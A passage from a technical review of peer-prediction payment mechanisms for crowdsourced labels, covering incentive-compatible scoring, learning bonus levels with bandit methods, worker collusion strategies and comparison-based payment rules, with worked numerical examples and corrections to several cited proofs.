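The left side of the second equation is −0.0104 for the honest workers and +0.0104 for the flipping ones. The difference is so small that the requester would need roughly 600 tasks with three labels each to put either value two standard errors from zero. She would need more if the classes were closer to equal. With exactly equal classes, the right side is zero in both cases and the third worker does not help. The 2018 draft suggests unbalancing the classes by adding or removing some tasks with known labels.

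The three counts determine both error rates and the class shares if the shares are unequal and the requester knows which label is more common (Theorem 5.3). The 2017 mechanism requires the requester to know the exact shares. Without knowing which label is more common, the requester could not tell whether the labels had been swapped. For example, suppose that workers have error rates of 20%. If they report honestly and 60% of restaurants are suitable, they produce the same pattern of reports as if they report the opposite of what they observe and 40% are suitable. Asking a fourth worker would not help, because matches among four or more workers add no information (Theorem 5.4).

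The new mechanism asks workers for probabilities instead of labels. This solves the minority problem, because a worker who sees −1 at a restaurant that is still probably suitable can report "69% suitable". To get a reference answer, the requester picks another worker's forecast and draws a label from it: a forecast of 69% becomes +1 with probability 0.69. She then scores the first worker's forecast with a proper scoring rule, corrected for errors in the reference answer.

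This mechanism uses no classifier and needs at least three workers for every task, so it loses the main saving of the 2017 scheme. A requester who wanted to keep the classifier could send only the repeated tasks to a third worker.

The mechanism is "dominantly truthful", meaning that each worker does best by reporting honestly whatever strategies the others use. If the others all flip their answers, the mechanism detects this from the estimated error rates and corrects the reference answer accordingly. Honesty is strictly better than any other strategy as long as the others' average report carries some information about the truth. If it carries none, every worker is paid zero whatever they report, so when all workers ignore the task, none of them gains by switching to honesty.

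The guarantee requires many workers and many tasks that are alike beforehand, and each worker must use the same strategy on all their tasks. The 2018 draft shows that the last condition is unavoidable. If workers could choose a different strategy for each task, one combination of strategies would reproduce the reference answers exactly, and no payment rule could make honesty strictly better than that combination.

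### A test on forecasts

Liu and colleagues tested the scores on 14 datasets of forecasts and quiz answers with known outcomes. Four came from the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, and each had 948 to 3,086 forecasters after the researchers removed people who had answered few questions. Three came from a 2018 competition run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The other seven came from MIT, where 20 to 51 people per dataset answered questions on topics such as state capitals and artwork prices.

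The researchers scored every forecaster twice, once against the true outcomes and once using only other people's forecasts. With the Brier score, which is based on a forecast's squared error, the two sets of scores had a correlation above 0.8 on 9 of the 14 datasets. None of four earlier methods reached that level on more than 6 datasets, and Correlated Agreement reached it on none. Results with a logarithmic score were similar. With a third score, based on how well forecasters ranked the questions by likelihood, all the methods did about equally well. Liu and colleagues caution that the earlier methods were not designed to recover accuracy scores.

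The new scores made weak forecasters look more accurate than they were, but were close to the true scores for good forecasters. On the version of the Brier score used here, 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. The regression line had a slope of 0.79 and passed almost through zero, so a forecaster whose true score was 1.0 received about 0.79 on average.

Nobody in these datasets was paid under the new rule, so the test supports using the rule to measure accuracy after the fact. It doesn't show whether people would report honestly if they were paid this way.

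### Workers who differ

A single pair of average error rates can hide large differences between workers. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues, 2020), first presented at the same 2017 conference as *Machine-Learning Aided Peer Prediction*, extends the Correlated Agreement mechanism to address these differences. When workers differ, which pairs of answers the mechanism should reward depends on who is answering, and learning this separately for every two workers would take far too many reports.

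Their solution is to sort workers into clusters by how they report, then learn which answers tend to occur together for each pair of clusters. In their example of students grading essays, one cluster grades accurately, another uses only the grades A and E, and a third swaps good grades for bad ones. The mechanism might learn to reward an A from the second cluster when an accurate grader gives a B, or when a student in the third cluster gives an E. The number of reports required then grows only in proportion to the number of workers.

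Under this mechanism, a coordinated strategy can earn at most slightly more than honest reporting, and ignoring the task earns strictly less. The possible gain comes partly from treating everyone in a cluster as identical and partly from errors in the learned correlations, which shrink as reports accumulate. On eight real crowdsourcing datasets, Agarwal and colleagues found that the clustering error was small even with few clusters.

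The mechanism is meant for tasks that are alike before workers answer them, unlike Liu and Chen's classifier scheme. Agarwal and colleagues think the Dasgupta–Ghosh payment can probably handle workers who differ from one another on yes/no questions without modification, so the clusters matter mainly when there are three or more possible answers.

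## Learning what bonus to offer

The payment rules described so far don't specify how much money a good score should earn. In *Sequential Peer Prediction*, Liu and Chen let the requester hire the same workers over many rounds, try different amounts, and infer from the answers how much effort workers make for each amount.

### How workers respond to a bonus

In the model, a worker labels a task correctly with probability $p_H$ if they look at it carefully, and with a lower probability $p_L$, which is at least 0.5, if they don't. Errors are equally likely in both classes. Looking carefully has a cost, which varies between workers and tasks and which the worker learns on receiving the task. The requester doesn't know the two accuracies or the distribution of costs.

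She pays a small fixed amount per label, plus a bonus $B$ multiplied by the Dasgupta–Ghosh payment. She then takes a majority vote on each task. She wants to choose the $B$ that maximises the chance that the majority is right, minus a constant η times the bonuses she pays per task.

A worker for whom effort is worthwhile at one cost would also find it worthwhile at any lower cost. In a symmetric equilibrium, workers therefore all share a threshold $c^*$ and look carefully whenever the cost is below it. If $F(c)$ is the share of cases in which the cost is at most $c$, the workers' average accuracy is

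$$\bar p = F(c^*)\,p_H + (1-F(c^*))\,p_L$$

Effort raises a worker's chance of matching another worker by $(p_H-p_L)(2\bar p-1)$. When the two classes are equally common, effort doesn't change the expected deduction, so the threshold is the cost at which

$$B\,(p_H-p_L)(2\bar p-1)=c^*$$

Suppose that $p_H$ is 0.9, $p_L$ is 0.6, and costs are spread evenly between $0 and $1. The equation then gives $c^* = 0.06B/(1-0.18B)$, up to the point at which everyone works. With three workers per task, the requester gets the following:

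| Bonus B | Tasks with effort | Worker accuracy | Matching rate | Majority correct | Average bonus per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60% | 52% | 65% | $0 |
| 2 | 19% | 66% | 55% | 73% | $0.10 |
| 3 | 39% | 72% | 59% | 81% | $0.28 |
| 4 | 86% | 86% | 76% | 94% | $1.02 |
| 4.17 | 100% | 90% | 82% | 97% | $1.33 |

Doubling the bonus from 2 to 4 more than quadruples effort. Workers who look carefully give one another better reference answers, which makes effort pay better. A requester who values ten percentage points of accuracy on a task at $1 (η = 0.1) would do best with a bonus of about 3.1.

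Liu and Chen's appendix starts from the same gain in matching, but the constant it gives for the equilibrium equation, $V_2$, does not appear to follow from it. That constant contains the factor $(1-2P_-)^2$, which is zero when the classes are equally common. Nobody would then work for a bonus of 2 or even 4, which contradicts the paper's Theorem 2, under which every positive bonus induces some effort. Expanding the gain directly gives a constant of $(p_H-p_L)(2p_L-1)$, or 0.06 here. With unequal classes, effort also raises the expected deduction. If 90% of tasks are +1 and each answer counts equally towards a match and a deduction, the requester needs a bonus about 2.8 times as large for the same effort.

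Theorem 2 requires $p_L$ to be above 0.5 and $F$ to be concave, meaning that high costs are no more common than low ones. Without concavity, one bonus can have several thresholds. If careful work cost every worker 40 cents on every task, a bonus of 3 would make effort worth 18 cents when nobody else works and 72 cents when everybody else does. Both situations would be equilibria, and the requester could not predict which one the bonus would produce.

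Even under these conditions, uninformative and flipped reporting remain equilibria, as under the single-round Dasgupta–Ghosh payment. If $p_L$ is exactly 0.5, doing no work is also an equilibrium, because a worker who looked carefully would be scored against coin tosses. Liu and Chen assume that workers settle on an equilibrium that pays them the most. To rule out flipping, they must also assume that workers report honestly when honesty and flipping pay the same.

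### From reported costs to matching rates

In an earlier mechanism, from *Learning to Incentivize* (Liu and Chen, 2016), the requester asks workers what effort would cost them and picks a cost limit at random in each learning round. Workers who report a cost below the limit earn the bonus if they match another worker. The rest receive it with a probability that doesn't depend on their answers. Workers who overstate their costs risk losing the chance to earn the bonus through effort, while those who understate them risk having to work at a loss.

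This requester already knows $p_H$, $p_L$ and the highest possible cost, $c_{\max}$. She can use them to calculate the smallest bonus that makes everyone work, $c_{\max}/\big((2p_H-1)(p_H-p_L)\big)$, which is again 4.17 in the worked case. But the mechanism pays for simple agreement, so workers earn more by all giving the same answer. Liu and Chen acknowledged this and conjectured that preventing collusion would be much harder among returning workers than in a single round.

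Their 2017 mechanism replaces simple agreement with the Dasgupta–Ghosh payment and no longer asks about costs. The requester learns from the matching rate $m$ instead. Because errors are equally likely in both classes, the earlier equation for the matching rate simplifies to $m=\bar p^2+(1-\bar p)^2$. Since accuracy is at least one half, this has one solution:

$$\bar p=\frac12+\frac{\sqrt{2m-1}}{2}$$

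If workers match on 68% of shared tasks, for example, the square root is 0.6 and their accuracy is 80%. Unlike estimating two separate error rates, this step doesn't require the requester to know the class shares. As before, she would get the same figure if every worker flipped their answers.

The estimate is least reliable when workers are least accurate. An error of one percentage point in the matching rate shifts the estimate by about 2.5 points at 60% accuracy, but by only 0.6 points at 90%. The requester must therefore know $p_L$ or a lower bound on it above 0.5, and she raises any estimate below that figure.

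### Stopping workers from steering the bonus

Returning workers could withhold effort early on to push up later bonuses. To prevent this, Liu and Chen split the workers at random into two groups. The requester sets each group's bonus using only the other group's answers, and compares each worker's answers only with those of reference workers in the same group. Withholding effort therefore cannot raise a worker's own later bonus or the bonus that determines how hard their reference workers try.

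A worker also cannot influence their own later bonuses through the other group. The requester learns only from exploration rounds, in which she tests bonus levels on a schedule fixed in advance. A worker in one group can change what the other group is offered in later rounds, but not which levels the requester tests on that group. If everyone else responds only to the current bonus, a worker does best by doing the same (Lemma 4).

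Lemma 6 is about workers who agree to withhold effort until the bonus exceeds what they need by some fixed amount. Any worker whose cost on a task is low enough gains by breaking the agreement. In the worked case with a bonus of 2, effort is worth 12 cents even if nobody else works, so a worker with a cost of 5 cents would rather work. The agreement is therefore not an equilibrium, although workers who could enforce it might still profit from it.

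Neither the two groups nor Lemma 6 stops the odd-and-even collusion described earlier. To prevent it, Liu and Chen shuffle the task and worker numbers and assign tasks so that workers who share one task do not share their other tasks. For example, four workers could receive tasks 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 4, and 3 and 4, respectively. The analysis then assumes that workers who collude on uninformative answers all give the same label to every task.

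### How much the learning costs

The requester treats the choice of bonus as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Over $T$ rounds, she divides the range of possible bonuses into about $T^z$ equally spaced levels and tries each one about $T^\theta\log T$ times. In the remaining rounds, she offers whichever level looks best so far. Her regret, the total loss compared with always offering the best bonus, has three parts:

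- **Exploration.** Trying $T^z$ levels $T^\theta\log T$ times each takes $T^{\theta+z}\log T$ rounds.
- **Estimation error.** By round $t$, the error in each estimated matching rate is about $t^{-\theta/2}$. The resulting losses add up to about $T^{1-\theta/2}$.
- **Gaps between levels.** The best bonus may lie between two levels, which costs about $T^{-z}$ per round, or $T^{1-z}$ in total.

More exploration reduces the estimation error, and more levels narrow the gaps between them, but both take up rounds. Setting the three exponents equal gives θ = 1/2 and z = 1/4, so the regret is of order $T^{3/4}$, apart from the logarithm (Theorem 8). The average loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero.

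It shrinks slowly. If $T$ is 10,000 and the constants are ignored, the requester has 10 bonus levels and tries each about 920 times, for about 9,200 rounds in total. She would first use what she has learned at about round 8,100. With a million rounds, exploration would still take up 44% of them.

Suppose that the ten levels in the worked case run from 0.5 to 5, with η = 0.1. The best bonus is then worth 0.72 per task to the requester, measured as accuracy minus the weighted payments. The average over the ten levels is 0.65, about the same as with no bonus, so she gains almost nothing until exploration ends. But exploration rounds use few labels, because the requester asks only two workers from each group.

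The printed bound also understates how much a low $p_L$ hurts. It contains the factor $1/\sqrt{2p_L-1}$, which is 2.2 when $p_L$ is 0.6. The proof assumes that the matching rate is never below $p_L$, but the answers of two workers with 60% accuracy match only 52% of the time. The factor should be $1/(2p_L-1)$, which is 5. This correction leaves the exponent of 3/4 unchanged.

The 2016 mechanism had lower regret, of order $T^{2/3}\log T$. The requester learns about every possible bonus at once from reported costs, but only about the bonus she offered from a matching rate. Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, achieve regret of order $N\sqrt T$ for $N$ workers and prove that no mechanism can do better in their setting. Their requester starts with payments that are safely high enough for honest work and lowers them as she learns how the workers'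 answers are correlated, without testing bonuses that might be too low.

In their example, two workers are each 90% accurate, the classes are equally common, and effort costs 10 cents. The cheapest suitable rule pays about 16 cents for a match and charges the same for a mismatch, so an honest worker receives exactly 10 cents on average. If the workers are only 80% accurate, they receive 5.6 cents and have no reason to work. Raising the stakes to $1 keeps them working as long as they are at least about 66% accurate, but costs 64 cents per label if they are 90% accurate.

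The two bounds are not directly comparable. Han and colleagues count only payments above the cost of effort as regret, and assume that this cost is known and constant. In their model, workers care only about the current round, and the requester needs true labels for a short initial phase.

### Workers who are not fully rational

The 2017 paper also includes a version for workers who don't follow the equilibrium. Each worker $i$ has their own accuracy $p_i(B)$ at each bonus, which may come from habit or any other behaviour. The requester first estimates the group's average accuracy $\bar p$ from its overall matching rate. She then uses $m_i$, the rate at which worker $i$ matches the others, to calculate

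$$p_i=\frac{m_i+\bar p-1}{2\bar p-1}$$

If the group is 80% accurate, a worker who matches the others 74% of the time is 90% accurate, and one who matches them half the time is guessing. This inference requires a "mean-field" assumption, that the group is so large that leaving out one worker doesn't change its average. Liu and Chen report a similar regret bound for this version. The bound compares the requester with one who always offers the best fixed bonus, but workers who adapt over time may respond better to a changing bonus.

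*Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing* (Hu, Liang, Liu and two colleagues, 2018) tests a way to learn what bonus to offer, using simulated workers. An algorithm infers the true labels from everyone's reports by repeatedly drawing plausible sets of labels. A worker's score on a task is the share of draws that agree with their answer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then chooses how much money to attach to the scores, learning by trial and error which choices lead to high estimated accuracy at low cost.

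In the simulations, ten workers labelled 100 tasks in each of 28 rounds, and the algorithm chose between four payment levels. The researchers compared it with the best fixed level, the best rule that set the level from the estimated accuracy, and the best schedule that changed the level every four rounds. They found all three by exhaustive search. The requester's total utility was as follows:

| Payment policy | Rational workers | Workers who sometimes choose worse strategies | Workers who adapt gradually |
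|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed level | 27.6 | 21.0 | 11.7 |
| Best accuracy-based rule | 27.6 | 21.0 | 12.3 |
| Best schedule | 27.8 | 21.3 | 17.5 |
| Learned policy | 27.2 | 21.0 | 15.7 |

Learning did not improve results with the first two kinds of worker, because a fixed payment was already close to optimal for them. With workers who adapted gradually, the learned policy beat the best fixed level by about a third. The best fixed level under the Dasgupta–Ghosh payment scored 11.5 with these workers. However, training was long, and the algorithm took just under 100 repetitions of the 28 rounds, or up to 280,000 tasks, to settle on a good policy. The table shows its results after 500 repetitions.

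Hu and colleagues do not split the workers into groups, so a worker's reports can affect their own later pay. Their proof that honest reporting is in a worker's long-run interest instead requires the payment levels to be far enough apart that one worker cannot make the algorithm switch between them.

### When workers learn what pays

Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, asked whether workers who learn from experience would end up reporting honestly. They studied two workers who answer a long series of yes/no tasks. For each report, a worker earns 1 if it matches the other's report on the same task and loses 1 if it matches the other's report on the previous task. This payment rule is a sequential form of the Correlated Agreement mechanism.

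A common standard for a learning method is "no regret", which means that in the long run the learner does about as well per round as with the best fixed strategy. Feng and colleagues prove that this is not enough to ensure honesty. In the odd-and-even collusion, for example, two workers both alternate between +1 and −1, so their reports always match on the current task and never on the previous one. Neither looks at any of the tasks, yet both earn the maximum in every round and so have no regret.

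The researchers then prove convergence for workers whose choices depend only on how much each of four strategies would have earned so far: reporting honestly, flipping the answer, always reporting +1 and always reporting −1. These workers must favour strategies with higher totals, treat strategies with equal totals alike, and almost always choose a strategy once its total is far enough ahead. Standard methods such as multiplicative weights, which raises a strategy's probability exponentially with its total, meet these conditions if their settings stay fixed.

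The proof relies on how the payments cancel. A worker who always says +1 can never accumulate more than 1, because each reward for matching is deducted in the next round. The total for flipping is the negative of the total for honesty. If one worker is honest and the other flips, both tend to lose until one changes strategy. If both are honest or both flip, the lead of the strategy they share tends to grow until they use it permanently.

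"Truthful convergence" in this theorem includes the case where both workers flip. The payment rule does not distinguish honesty from flipping, so workers who start with no preference are equally likely to end up honest or flipping.

A November 2026 revision corrects the published theorem by adding the condition that the chance of not choosing the leading strategy must fall quickly enough as the lead grows, which is true of multiplicative weights. Without this condition, the proof shows only that the probability that workers choose the shared strategy approaches one, so occasional departures from it might never stop. The revision also explains that the paper's simulations, 400 runs of 800 rounds for each learning method, do not verify the theorem, because they used observations that violated its assumptions and counted workers as having converged even if they had settled on the same uninformative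 strategy.

### Paying for comparisons

The Dasgupta–Ghosh payment requires tasks that are alike before anyone answers them, which comparisons between items are not. Developers use such comparisons to train language models on human preferences. If people prefer tuna to squid and squid to egg, they will probably prefer tuna to egg. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) base a payment rule on this relationship between the answers.

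Suppose that a worker says tuna is better than egg. The requester asks a second worker whether squid is better than egg, and a third whether squid is better than tuna. An honest worker who prefers tuna to egg should think a "yes" from the second worker more likely than a "yes" from the third. With each answer coded as +1 or −1, the payment is

$$s_1s_2-s_1s_3$$

where $s_1$ is the worker's own answer and $s_2$ and $s_3$ are the other two. The worker earns 2 for matching only the second worker, loses 2 for matching only the third, and otherwise gets nothing. Honesty is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy pays more, although flipping pays the same.

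The rule makes honesty strictly best whenever the second answer is more likely than the third to match the worker's own, whichever answer the worker observed. Chen and colleagues also prove that any payment that does this in all such cases is the same rule, multiplied by a positive constant and shifted by an amount that the worker's report doesn't affect.

They tested the rule on existing data in which 249 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. They chose people with similar backgrounds so that their tastes would fit the model better, and averaged each person's payment over 100 random sets of three items. Over 75% of people received a positive payment with the real rankings, compared with about 50% when everyone's comparisons were replaced with random answers. A related rule rewards people for agreeing with friends more than with strangers. On data from 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm, the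 average payment was 0.37 for true answers about whether they listened to Lady Gaga and close to zero for random answers.

The rule assumes that people have broadly similar tastes, so it may fail where opinions are polarised. It also ignores the effort people put in, so it does not address how large the payments should be. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rule could be extended to a simple choice between working and not working, but they expect that balancing payments against the value of the data would require a major overhaul of the framework.
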